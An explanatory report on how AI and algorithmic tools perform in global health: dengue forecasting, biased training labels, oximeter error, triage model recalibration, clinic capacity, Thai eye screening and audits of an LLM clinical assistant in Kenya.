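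A trial in the Mekong Delta aims to test whether dengue warnings lead health workers to act earlier, and whether earlier action leads to fewer outbreaks. Researchers from Australia, the United States and Vietnam announced it in December 2025. It will evaluate E-Dengue, a platform that forecasts dengue risk one to three months ahead for local health authorities. Southern Cross University's *Can dengue outbreaks be predicted?* (2025) describes a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole areas, rather than individual people, to have the platform or not. The researchers planned to introduce the platform in selected districts in early 2026 and run the trial until 2028.

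The Ebola projection was hard to judge because it may have influenced the response. Randomisation addresses this problem by letting researchers see what happens in areas where nobody receives the platform's warnings. They could also run the software for those areas without releasing the results, to measure its accuracy where it can't have influenced the response.

The forecasts will probably be imperfect. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* (Draidi Areed, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for the same region by members of the E-Dengue team, who tried 72 models and combined five. Between 2017 and 2022, the ensemble was 69% accurate three months ahead, compared with 58% for a reference model. It was less accurate in 2019 and 2022, when dengue did not follow its usual season. The researchers suggest COVID-19 as a possible reason, but that could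 only apply to 2022.

The trial faces several difficulties. Infected people travel between areas, so successful mosquito control in one may also protect its neighbours and hide part of the benefit. If the next few seasons are quiet, there may be too few outbreaks to compare. Health workers who receive warnings may test more patients and report more dengue, which would make the platform look harmful. Vietnam abolished its districts in 2025, so the researchers may have to redraw the areas they planned to compare.

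Southern Cross University also says that early action has already reduced outbreaks in pilot provinces, but it gives no figures or comparison areas. No trial results are available yet. If the trial finds no reduction in dengue, the researchers will need to check whether health workers acted on the warnings, since an accurate forecast can't prevent illness where there is no insecticide or nobody to spray it.

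## What goes wrong when the data leave people out or mislabel their needs?

Triage scores, medicine allocations and dengue forecasts all start from records of people who reached care. If some people rarely reach a clinic, or the clinic records something other than how ill they are, software can underestimate their needs even when it matches the records perfectly. Faulty instruments cause similar errors, and so does moving a model to a hospital with different patients.

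### People who never reach a clinic

*Algorithmic governance in artificial intelligence-driven health systems* (Naidoo and Naidoo, 2026) describes how rural and low-income people in southern Africa are left out of health data. Their clinics often lack digital systems. Genetic sequencing of pathogens, which helps officials trace an outbreak, requires equipment and specialists found mainly in large hospitals, so laboratories sequence rural outbreaks late or not at all. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes*, an article by one of the same researchers, adds that patients who move between provinces can have incomplete medical histories. A risk score that treats an unrecorded diagnosis as no diagnosis will rate these patients as healthier than they are. The weaker results for Hindi and Telugu in Roman script may have a similar cause, since models were probably trained on less of this text.

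Naidoo and Naidoo's paper is a commentary with no new data, and some of its claims about vaccine algorithms during COVID-19 are conjecture. Researchers have measured underreporting in Ifanadiana, a rural district of Madagascar where more than 70% of people live over an hour's travel from a health centre. Evans, Ihantamalala and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a zero-corrected, gravity model estimator reduces bias*, estimated that clinic records captured only 26.5% of the district's symptomatic malaria cases. Reported malaria fell steeply with distance from the nearest health centre, so a model trained on the raw counts would predict little malaria in remote places. For Madagascar as a whole, *Spatio-temporal mapping of Madagascar’s Malaria Indicator Survey results* cites a WHO estimate that about 31% of clinical malaria cases reach the central surveillance system.

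Evans and colleagues correct the counts for each community of about 1,000 people in three steps:

1. They estimate the community's access to care from visits for illnesses other than malaria. Access is higher near well-staffed clinics that charge no fees, and lower where many people compete for the same clinic.
2. They look for months with no reported malaria in which the season and the level of access make a zero unlikely. They replace these zeros with estimates based on nearby places and months, because scaling up a zero still gives zero.
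3. They convert access into the share of cases that clinics probably detect, and scale up the reported cases accordingly. If a community reports 6 cases and clinics detect 20%, the estimate is about 30.

After the correction, estimated malaria rates no longer fell with distance. That is weak evidence for the method, because the researchers tuned the third step to remove this pattern. If remote communities really have less malaria, the tuning would hide it. A 2021 household survey that tested children for malaria provides a better check, and the correction doubled the agreement between the clinic data and the survey on where malaria was most common. But the corrections are so large that the estimates depend far more on the model than on the patients anyone saw. They multiplied a community's annual malaria rate by about nine on average, and by as much as 76 even among communities that had reported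 some cases.

Forecasting researchers already use this method. *Increasing the resolution of malaria early warning systems* describes a system whose developers corrected the case counts this way before fitting their model. Health programmes can instead go and find the missing people. By December 2024, a South African programme described in Gavi's article had screened more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis, using 33 mobile clinics and software that helps read chest X-rays. Mobile clinics cost more than a statistical correction, but they can also treat people or refer them.

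### Spending in place of illness

Even complete records can mislead if developers train a model on the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, using patient data from 2013 to 2015 at a large American hospital. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital used this prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% of predicted cost qualified automatically.

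At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the algorithm predicted costs, and Black patients, who faced more barriers to care, had annual costs US$1,801 lower than White patients with the same number of conditions. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data could not have fixed the problem. A routine calibration check would have found little wrong either, because the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

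To see what a different label would do, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the model identified fewer of the most expensive patients. Accounts of the study often quote a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This change shows the size of the original gap, and none of the models they trained came close to eliminating it.

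Madagascar's malaria data contain a similar gap, although no algorithm was using them to ration care. Communities whose nearest health centre charged no fees reported 2.48 times as much malaria as communities whose centre charged them. A planner who treated reported cases as a measure of need would give the communities with free care about two and a half times as many malaria drugs per person. Fees may not explain the whole difference, because the charity that paid them also supplied some health centres with staff and equipment, and one of the communities with free care had a real outbreak in 2018.

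The remedy is to choose a label that measures need more directly, such as the share of children who test positive in a household survey. Developers use spending, reported cases or, for Smart Triage, hospital admission because these labels cost less to collect.

### Oximeters that read too high

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs. Melanin in the skin also absorbs light, and many studies have found that readings are too high in people with dark skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, compared five cheap fingertip devices with laboratory blood tests in 903 intensive-care patients in England. The researchers measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level,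 the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

That small difference caused many more missed cases. When a patient's true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% from 7.6% to 62.2% of the time on dark skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

A small measurement error can miss many patients if their readings are close to the limit. One of the danger signs added to Smart Triage is an oxygen saturation below 90%. Suppose 100 children are truly below 90%, and 40 of them are at 89%. An oximeter that reads one point too high will miss all 40, unless another sign or the equation flags them. In the equation, the same error changes the triage category only for children whose result is near a cut-off.

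Most patients in Uganda and Kenya have dark skin, so the main danger there is that staff will miss low oxygen throughout the queue. An equation fitted to readings from Ugandan children should partly correct for the average error, because its weights were chosen to suit those readings. A fixed limit of 90% makes no such correction. The equation's correction also stops working if the hospital switches to an oximeter with a different error. Kigo and colleagues used a Masimo oximeter, and the wide range among the five English devices suggests that a hospital should test any cheaper replacement.

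The size of the error in African clinics is uncertain. Martin and colleagues studied critically ill adults, whose poor circulation can make the bias worse. Half of the 18 prospective clinical studies in a 2024 review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy*, found no inaccuracy related to skin tone, but the largest of those nine included only one person with dark skin. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* lists severe anaemia, a common complication of malaria, as another cause of error. Many patients get no reading at all. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a Lancet commission report, found that staff used an oximeter on only 19% of people who came to general hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, and almost never in primary care.

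Regulators have responded slowly. The current international standard for oximeters requires tests on only ten people and does not mention skin tone, according to Martin and colleagues. It also relies on a measure of overall error that barely changed with skin tone in their study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended testing on diverse skin tones since 2013. But Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries the FDA has published since 2016 for newly cleared oximeters mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

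In January 2025, the FDA proposed stricter tests in a draft of *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, with at least 150 participants of varied skin tones. The recommendations are not binding and are still listed as a draft on the FDA's web page. Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points between skin tones, which is at the upper end of the differences they found. A device could therefore pass and still miss many more cases in people with dark skin.

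Better hardware may eventually solve the problem. Ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes, which give off a spread of wavelengths, and melanin filters some of these more than others. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, found almost no difference by skin tone when a laser supplied a single wavelength, but the FDA has not approved the device. Meanwhile, clinics can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading, because it varies between devices and with the oxygen level. Martin and colleagues advise giving more weight to the trend in a patient's readings than to any single one, but a triage nurse who sees a child only once has no trend to look at.

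### Moving a model to another hospital

Smart Triage greatly overestimated children's risks when Kigo and colleagues took it from Jinja to two Kenyan hospitals. This was partly because Jinja is in a malaria zone and the Kenyan hospitals are not, so fewer of the Kenyan children were pale from anaemia.

The researchers corrected the constant at the start of the equation with this formula, in which the odds are p/(1 − p):

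change in constant = ln(observed odds / average predicted odds)

At Kiambu, 4.5% of children had the outcome (odds of 0.048), while the published constants imply an average predicted risk of about 15% (odds of 0.176). The adjustment of ln(0.048/0.176), or about −1.3, lowered the constant from −32.888 to −34.201.

This worked better at one hospital than at the other. Kigo and colleagues used a statistical test in which a low p-value means predicted and observed risks still differ.

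| | Kiambu | Mbagathi |
|---|---|---|
| p-value before the correction | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| p-value after the correction | 0.31 | below 0.01 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The calibration slope explains the difference. A slope of 1 means the gaps between children's predicted risks are about the right size, as at Kiambu, where only the overall level was wrong. At Mbagathi, the gaps were too wide. If the equation gave one child twice the odds of another, the real ratio was only about 1.65. Changing the constant moves every child's score by the same amount, so it can't narrow those gaps. Multiplying the weights by 0.72 would narrow them, and the constant would then need resetting. Neither step changes the order of the children, so a hospital where the equation ranks children poorly needs new weights, as Zhang and colleagues found for newborns.

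Each hospital needs its own data for this. Kigo and colleagues calculated that their validation needed at least 1,117 children. A health centre that sees ten children a day would take almost four months to record that many, and it would have to follow up those it sent home. The team is looking for a way to predict the right constant from facts a hospital already knows, such as its admission rate or local malaria prevalence. Tuberculosis programmes face a similar task when they choose local thresholds for X-ray software.

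A correction can also go out of date. If a hospital resets the constant in the dry season, when 5% of children need admission, and that share doubles in the malaria season, the average prediction will then be too low unless the children's measurements reflect the whole change. Time of day may matter too. Research nurses in Kenya enrolled children only on weekdays between 8 am and 5 pm, and Kigo and colleagues note that sicker children are more likely to come in at night. The same kind of shift occurred in Vietnam in 2022, when dengue peaked months early and D-MOSS failed.

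### Two districts with the same disease

Errors in the data can also grow if officials act on them. Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 malaria cases a year, but clinics detect 80% of them in A and 40% in B, so A reports 800 cases and B reports 400. If the ministry divides 1,200 treatment packs in proportion to reported cases, A gets twice as many as B for the same amount of disease.

Suppose next that supplies improve detection, because patients are more willing to visit a clinic that has medicine. If every 100 packs raise detection by two percentage points, A rises to 96% and B to 48%. The gap in reported cases widens from 400 to 480, but A still gets twice as many packs as B. B would start to catch up once A detected all its cases.

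The split becomes more unequal if detection in B falls, perhaps because its clinics run out of packs and patients stop coming. In the table, detection rises by five points a year in A and falls by five in B. Each district happens to receive as many packs as it reports cases.

| Year | True cases in each district | Reported cases and packs, A | Reported cases and packs, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
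| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 850 | 350 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 3.0 |

By the third year, an official could easily conclude that malaria is spreading in A and declining in B. Software that refits its weights every year would make the same mistake.

Dividing each district's reports by its detection rate gives 1,000 cases in both, so each would get 600 packs. This requires a good estimate of detection. If officials believe that B detects 50% of its cases, they will put its total at 800 instead of 1,000. An equal split would also, at first, leave A 200 packs short for the patients who come to its clinics and B with 200 left over, because most of B's sick people never arrive. Officials would do better to use the corrected figures to decide where to send tests, outreach workers and money to replace fees, and then increase B's supply of packs as more patients come.

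### Would people do better with the same data?

Defenders of these systems can reply, and are largely correct, that officials already use flawed data to allocate resources. Sierra Leone's old spreadsheet, for example, counted past shortages as low need. It would be unfair to reject software for an error that the existing method shares.

People don't necessarily correct such errors either. In the American hospital, doctors reviewed many of the algorithm's suggestions and could draw on their own knowledge of the patients. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors were already working from the algorithm's scores, so the comparison doesn't show whom they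 would have chosen without it.

A district manager may know things that aren't in any database, such as that a bridge is down or a clinic's nurse has left. Software can apply a correction like the Madagascan one to every community each month, which no manager could do by hand. A trial could compare managers' usual allocation with software using raw reports and software using corrected reports. Researchers would randomly assign groups of districts to each method and give every group its own fixed stock, so that extra packs for one group would not come out of another's.

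The outcome would have to be measured outside the clinics, because reported cases and medicines dispensed, the measure used in Sierra Leone, both leave out people who never arrive. Researchers could visit randomly chosen households, test children for malaria, ask whether those with a recent fever received treatment, and compare the answers by distance from the nearest clinic. For triage, they could apply the software and the existing rules to the same patients and judge both by an outcome that clinicians don't decide. Kamau and colleagues came close to this when they looked at the children who died and compared how many each method had rated as emergencies.

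## What happens when a warning reaches a clinic or district that cannot act on it?

Accurate data and a well-fitted model are no help to a clinic that has nobody free to see the patients its software flags. Staff may also be unable to act on a correct warning because the power is off, the ambulance has no fuel, the laboratory has run out of test kits or the district has already spent its budget. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues in a Stanford article that researchers concentrate on how well a model performs and neglect whether it is useful. His team is one of the few that check whether a hospital has the capacity to act on a model's output.

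### Sixty places for 116 patients

The triage tool in the first example flagged 116 of 1,000 patients, including 18 of the 20 who were critically ill. Suppose the clinic can see only 60 of the 116 in time. If staff take them in random order, they will see, on average, about nine of the critically ill patients in time (18 × 60/116). The tool's sensitivity is still 90%, but the clinic's effective sensitivity, the share of critically ill patients whom the tool flags and staff see in time, is about 47%.

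That is much better than no tool, since 60 patients chosen at random from the 1,000 would include only one who was critically ill. But a more sensitive tool could make things worse. If the developers raised sensitivity to 95% by letting specificity fall to 80%, the tool would flag 19 critically ill patients and 196 others, and only about five of the 19 would get one of the 60 places.

Later shortages reduce the number again. If a third of the nine need a drug that is out of stock, only six get proper treatment in time.

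The clinic has several ways to use its 60 places better.

| Method | Critically ill patients seen in time, out of 20 | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random order among the 116 | 9 | 47% |
| Highest scores first | 16 | 82% |
| Higher alert threshold | 16 | 80% |
| Quick second test by an assistant | 16 | 81% |
| Quick second test by the clinicians | 14 | 69% |

The first two remedies use the higher threshold from the earlier example, at which the tool flagged about 45 patients, 16 of them critically ill. With graded scores, staff see those 45 first and give the other 15 places to some of the remaining 71. This requires few extra resources, but someone has to keep reordering the queue as people arrive, and the tool must produce a score. Penda's AI Consult returns only three colours, so it could not rank the patients within its red group.

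Raising the threshold is simpler and leaves 15 places for patients without a flag. But it also removes the flags from two more critically ill patients, so if a second nurse arrives at noon, she could not tell from the screen that she should look for them. Graded scores suit a clinic whose staffing changes from day to day.

Suppose the second test takes two minutes, detects 90% of the critically ill patients among those flagged and correctly clears 70% of the others. About 46 people would remain, few enough for clinicians to see them all. But testing all 116 takes nearly four hours. If the clinicians do it themselves, and a consultation takes 11 minutes as in the Kenyan trial, they lose time for 21 of their 60 consultations. The test also has to measure something new, because a second reading from the same faulty oximeter will probably repeat the first one's error.

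None of these methods adds staff. If the clinic had only 20 places and filled them at random from the 45 patients above the higher threshold, it would reach about seven of the critically ill patients. Ranking the 45 more finely would help somewhat, but adding a nurse would probably help more.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening project in Thailand is the best-documented case of accurate software running into such limits. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness without early treatment. Thailand had 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to the 2019 paper *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half the ophthalmologists worked in Bangkok, and most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise.

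Under the existing system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to 10 weeks. Google's software could in principle return a result in under 10 minutes, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that limited resources made it hard for clinics to take photographs that met the model's minimum standard for image quality. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the problem to training the model on high-quality images and argues that Google should have studied the nurses' routines before deploying the system.

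Software that grades a blurred photograph may miss disease, so there is good reason to reject such photographs. But if the clinic cannot get a better picture, the safe course is to refer the patient to a specialist, and someone with healthy eyes may lose a day's wages on a 200 km round trip because of a worn camera. Some people will not go, and others may refuse screening once they hear it could lead to such a trip. A programme can reduce these trips by having a specialist review rejected photographs remotely, though that brings back some of the waiting that the software was meant to remove.

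A larger study found that the software graded eyes well in ordinary primary care. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The results for sight-threatening disease were as follows.

| | Software | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
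| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The software caught about seven more cases in every 100 without raising more false alarms. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study, but retina specialists set the reference standard. The study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the results don't show how the software would perform in a clinic with no specialist to check the images.

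The sites referred 31.5% of the patients, for suspected disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its initial target of screening 60% of people with diabetes and referred 31.5% of those screened, eye doctors would receive about 850,000 referrals, an average of roughly 570 each, and those outside Bangkok could receive almost twice that number. The software would save specialists some time by reading photographs, but faster reading doesn't shorten the wait for laser treatment.

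In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) similarly note that specialist care might not be available after a referral, and that nobody had shown whether patients were more likely to attend their referral appointment when they got their result on the spot. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because a referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient reaches a doctor who can treat them.

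Yuan and Lee also list slow internet connections and camera faults among the study's practical difficulties. A slow connection matters most on a busy day. If each photograph takes a minute to upload, uploading two for each of 100 patients takes more than three hours. Running the software on a computer in the clinic avoids the upload, but somebody has to maintain the computer and keep it powered.

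Researchers in Thailand have also tried graded scores. *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* describes a study of patients with mild or no retinopathy at four centres. The software predicted each patient's risk of getting worse, and the centres scheduled the next year's screening in order of that risk. The researchers measured what share of the patients who got worse were in the first half of the schedule. A random order would put about 50% of them there, so the software's benefit is only the excess over 50%.

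### Forecasts with no response attached

Published work on outbreaks has focused more on warnings than on responses. WHO's 2026 policy brief *Artificial intelligence in climate adaptation and health* reviewed 50 records covering 38 countries and areas of the Western Pacific between 2017 and 2025. Most described forecasting, risk maps or early warning, and fewer described software that guided operations, allocated resources or strengthened health services, according to PINA's *WHO urges Pacific to build AI capacity to tackle climate-related health risks* (2026). The brief concludes that predictions are valuable only where a health system has the "absorptive capacity" to act on them. It places Fiji, Kiribati, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu at an early stage, still needing better disease surveillance, weather stations, internet connections and trained staff.

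The imbalance may partly reflect what is easy to publish. Researchers can test a forecast on stored data, but to study the response they need a ministry to take part, a budget and an outbreak. A district that sprays for mosquitoes after a warning may never write about it. The Pacific is also under-represented in the research, so the review cannot show how often Pacific health departments ignore warnings.

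Other accounts support this, though they are not strong evidence. In Health Policy Watch's *Linking Climate and Weather Data with Health*, a deputy head of the World Meteorological Organization said that only 23% of national health authorities use climate and weather data in their planning. *Climate crisis and health, and AI at the intersection*, a February 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that Indian cities have enough warnings but too little preparation. It criticizes municipalities for sending out water tankers only after the first heat deaths and fogging for mosquitoes only after dengue cases have surged.

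### Agreeing the response in advance

One remedy is a plan, written before the season starts, that sets out which forecast will trigger a response, what officials will do, who is responsible and where the money will come from. Its main benefit is that it saves time. Suppose a dengue forecast gives eight weeks' notice, but approving the budget takes four weeks and delivering the insecticide takes another six. The insecticide would arrive two weeks after the outbreak begins if officials waited for the forecast before seeking approval, but two weeks before it if they had already approved the money.

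A plan can also use cheaper actions for weaker warnings. In the earlier example, spraying was worthwhile above a 20% chance of an outbreak. Phoning clinics to check their stocks might cost US$500 and prevent US$10,000 in losses, so it is worthwhile above a 5% chance.

Funding is harder to arrange than the formula suggests, because dengue tends to be bad in many districts at once. Suppose each of ten districts triggers a US$20,000 response in three years out of ten. The average cost is US$60,000 a year, but the fund needs US$200,000 in a year when all ten do. Automatic payments also make calibration more important. With probabilities as unreliable as D-MOSS's were in 2020, a fund could spend all its money on false alarms before a real outbreak came. Officials could keep the right to block a payment, but each review would use up some of the time the plan was meant to save.

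Laos has begun to build such a system. In December 2025, its health ministry and WHO trained national and provincial officials to use the Early Warning, Alert and Response System (EWARS), according to WHO's *Strengthening national and subnational capacity for dengue preparedness through EWARS* (2025). EWARS forecasts dengue from case reports and climate data, and is separate from EARS, the alarm formula tested in Brazil. The officials practised using EWARS forecasts to trigger predefined actions, such as controlling mosquitoes, preparing clinics and laboratories, and informing the public. The Green Climate Fund supports the work.

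Laos has a forecast, a list of actions and a donor, but the system was not yet fully operational at the time of the training. A rehearsal cannot show whether insecticide and staff will reach a district during a real alert. The ministry could find out by recording when each alert was issued, when the money arrived and when the first team went out, then comparing the delays with the weeks of notice the forecast gave.

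Many countries lack a donor for such plans. Lancet Countdown's *Health Evidence to Inform Adaptation Discussions at COP31* (2026) reports a substantial gap between what countries say they need to protect health from climate change and the international money available. It also calls for more predictable funding, which matters because a district may go three years without needing a response and then need one within a week.

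### When money, data or a supplier disappears

A working system can fail when funders stop paying for what it depends on, as when donors sent Sierra Leone too few medicines to allocate. In 2025, the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and ended or suspended much of its health aid. The cuts halted the Demographic and Health Surveys Program, whose household surveys gave many poorer countries their best figures on child deaths and malaria. Such surveys are also one of the few ways to check whether clinic records miss people who live far from a clinic.

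The effect on outbreak detection is hard to measure, because a country that loses surveillance staff also loses the records that would show what it missed. But the earlier dengue example shows how detection software could miss an outbreak. In that example, 11 patients in one week exceeded the alarm limit of nine. If half of the clinics had stopped reporting that week, the software would have received five or six cases and raised no alarm, and the week would have looked ordinary to officials.

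A moving baseline then adapts to the missing reports. After a few months at half the usual counts, the limit falls to about 4.5. When the clinics start reporting again, an ordinary week of five patients triggers a false alarm. An inexpensive remedy is for the software to show how many clinics reported beside the number of cases, and to alert staff when fewer clinics report. Someone still has to phone the clinics that have stopped reporting, and an aid cut may have removed that person's job too.

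A supplier can also go out of business. Babyl, a Rwandan service through which nurses and doctors gave consultations by phone, had registered more than two million people. Its British parent company, Babylon Health, signed a ten-year agreement with Rwanda's government in 2020 but collapsed financially in 2023, and Babyl closed even though it had patients and staff.

The risk depends on how easily a health service can replace what it loses. Penda can switch to another company's LLM but would have to retest its instructions. A hospital that uses Smart Triage could compute the published equation on any tablet. A clinic that buys X-ray software has fewer options, because it would need a new threshold for a different product.

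A ministry can reduce the damage by requiring certain terms in its contract with the supplier: regular copies of patient records in a format other software can read, several months' notice before a closure, and a right to keep running the last version. Suppliers will probably charge more for these terms, and the right to run old software is of little use without someone who can maintain it. Clinics also need paper forms and occasional practice in using them, which takes staff time even in years when nothing goes wrong.

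## Do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

Even a clinic with enough staff, medicines and electricity needs someone to notice when the software is wrong, and health services usually leave that to the clinician. In research in Kenya, clinical officers stopped fewer than half of an LLM's harmful recommendations and ignored most of its helpful ones.

### What a clinician needs

To catch an error, a clinician needs knowledge independent of the software, time to use it, access to the reasons for the advice, and freedom to disagree. For example, Korom and colleagues report that an officer at Penda Health prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult failed to suggest a safer one. To catch the mistake, the officer had to know already that the medicine was dangerous, have time to ask about pregnancy, be able to see whether the software had considered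 it, and be free to prescribe something else.

Clinicians have the least knowledge and time where these tools are most wanted. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult. Reasons for the software's advice are easier to supply, and AI Consult gives one with every colour rating, but a clinic without a laboratory may be unable to check it. Penda's officers were free to overrule the software, but a junior nurse may feel less able to do so if a manager counts dismissed alerts.

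Njeri also describes a case in which the arrangement worked. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until the software displayed a yellow notice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She could test this advice in a minute with a stethoscope. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, advice that is harder to verify is riskier because people are more likely to defer to the software.

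### The 2024 audit

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Kenyan doctors to review a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. In each consultation, an officer had used the earlier, on-request version of AI Consult. The doctors compared the officer's notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

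| What the doctors found | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the officer's own notes | 547 |
| Risk fully removed after the advice | 67 |
| Risk partly removed after the advice | 51 |
| Harmful recommendation from the software | 115 |
| Officer adopted it fully | 25 |
| Officer adopted it partly | 42 |
| Officer did not act on it | 48 |

Officers stopped 48 (42%) of the 115 harmful recommendations. The other 67, about one in every 22 consultations reviewed, reached the final notes at least in part. The advice also led officers to remove a risk from their own notes in 118 consultations. The detailed results show that the removal was only partial in 51 of these, although the paper's abstract describes it as full in all 118.

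Agweyu and colleagues report that officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. The 22% seems to be 118 divided by all 547 notes with a safety concern. Officers followed helpful advice in 118 consultations and did not follow it in 362, so a fairer figure is 118 out of 480, or 25%.

Inertia explains much of the gap between how often officers adopted harmful and helpful advice, rather than a preference for bad advice. The researchers rechecked the 37 harmful recommendations that the doctors had rated as major. Many were matters of judgement, and most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. Officers adopted that kind of advice by leaving their notes unchanged, but had to change them to adopt helpful advice. They made no changes in response to the software in 62% of consultations. One doctor also gave 10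 of the 37 major ratings.

Some of the software's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to spot. It read "FGC", an abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is not unusual at Nairobi's altitude. It was much harder to spot when the software left out a critical possible diagnosis, as it did in 37 consultations, because the officer has to think of the missing diagnosis independently.

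The audit provides little evidence about what happened to patients. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose officers received harmful advice, and found no resulting harm. A patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in those records. Even with perfect follow-up, finding no harm among 67 patients would be compatible with a true harm rate of about 4%.

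The software did not necessarily save 118 people. The doctors expected no harm, or thought it unlikely, in 54% of the consultations where the officer's own notes raised a concern. The study also had no comparison group, and officers may have asked for advice mainly on difficult cases.

### Ignoring good advice

In the 2026 trial of the automatic version, Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

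Officers rejected the software's advice outright only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed it at least in part. The physicians evidently expected officers to do nearly everything that a sound alert recommended. This may be too strict, since an officer might skip a test because the patient can't afford it and not record the reason. The physicians had also read the software's advice, which may have swayed their judgement.

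Still, doctors elsewhere also fail to use good advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, American physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

Clinicians who have to request advice may not ask for it when they most need it, because someone who is confidently wrong sees no reason to ask. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, a study of the first version of Penda's tool, reports that officers used it in only 22% of visits between February and October 2024. The study warns that relying on requests leads to underuse by overconfident clinicians.

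Human oversight can therefore fail in two directions. Clinicians can accept the software's advice when their own judgement or the evidence should overrule it, which is called automation bias. They can also reject sound advice, which has no equally common name but can do as much damage. If an officer and the software disagree 100 times and the software is right 80 times, an officer who always overrules it will reject correct advice 80 times, while one who always defers to it will accept wrong advice 20 times.

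| How the officer responds | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 90% of good advice and 50% of bad | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Accepts 25% of good advice and 58% of bad, as in the audit | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With software this accurate, an officer who rejects 10% of the good advice must also reject more than 40% of the bad advice to do better than one who accepts everything.

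The audit's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. If officers had followed every recommendation, they would have acted on 362 more helpful ones and 48 more harmful ones. Following them all would have been better unless a harmful recommendation did more than 7.5 times as much damage as a helpful one prevented.

The calculation suggests that training officers only to be more sceptical could easily do harm. But it is not a good argument for always following the model's advice, because it counts partial changes as whole ones and relies on ratings that mostly came from a single doctor per record. One fatal prescription can also outweigh many small improvements, and officers who have stopped thinking for themselves won't notice if a new version of the model is worse.

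### How Penda got officers to respond

When Penda began its 2025 rollout of AI Consult, the tool's red alerts made very little difference. Penda also ran the tool silently for officers who couldn't see it, and in both groups 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. By the end of the study, the share had fallen to 20% among officers with the tool and was still 40% among the others.

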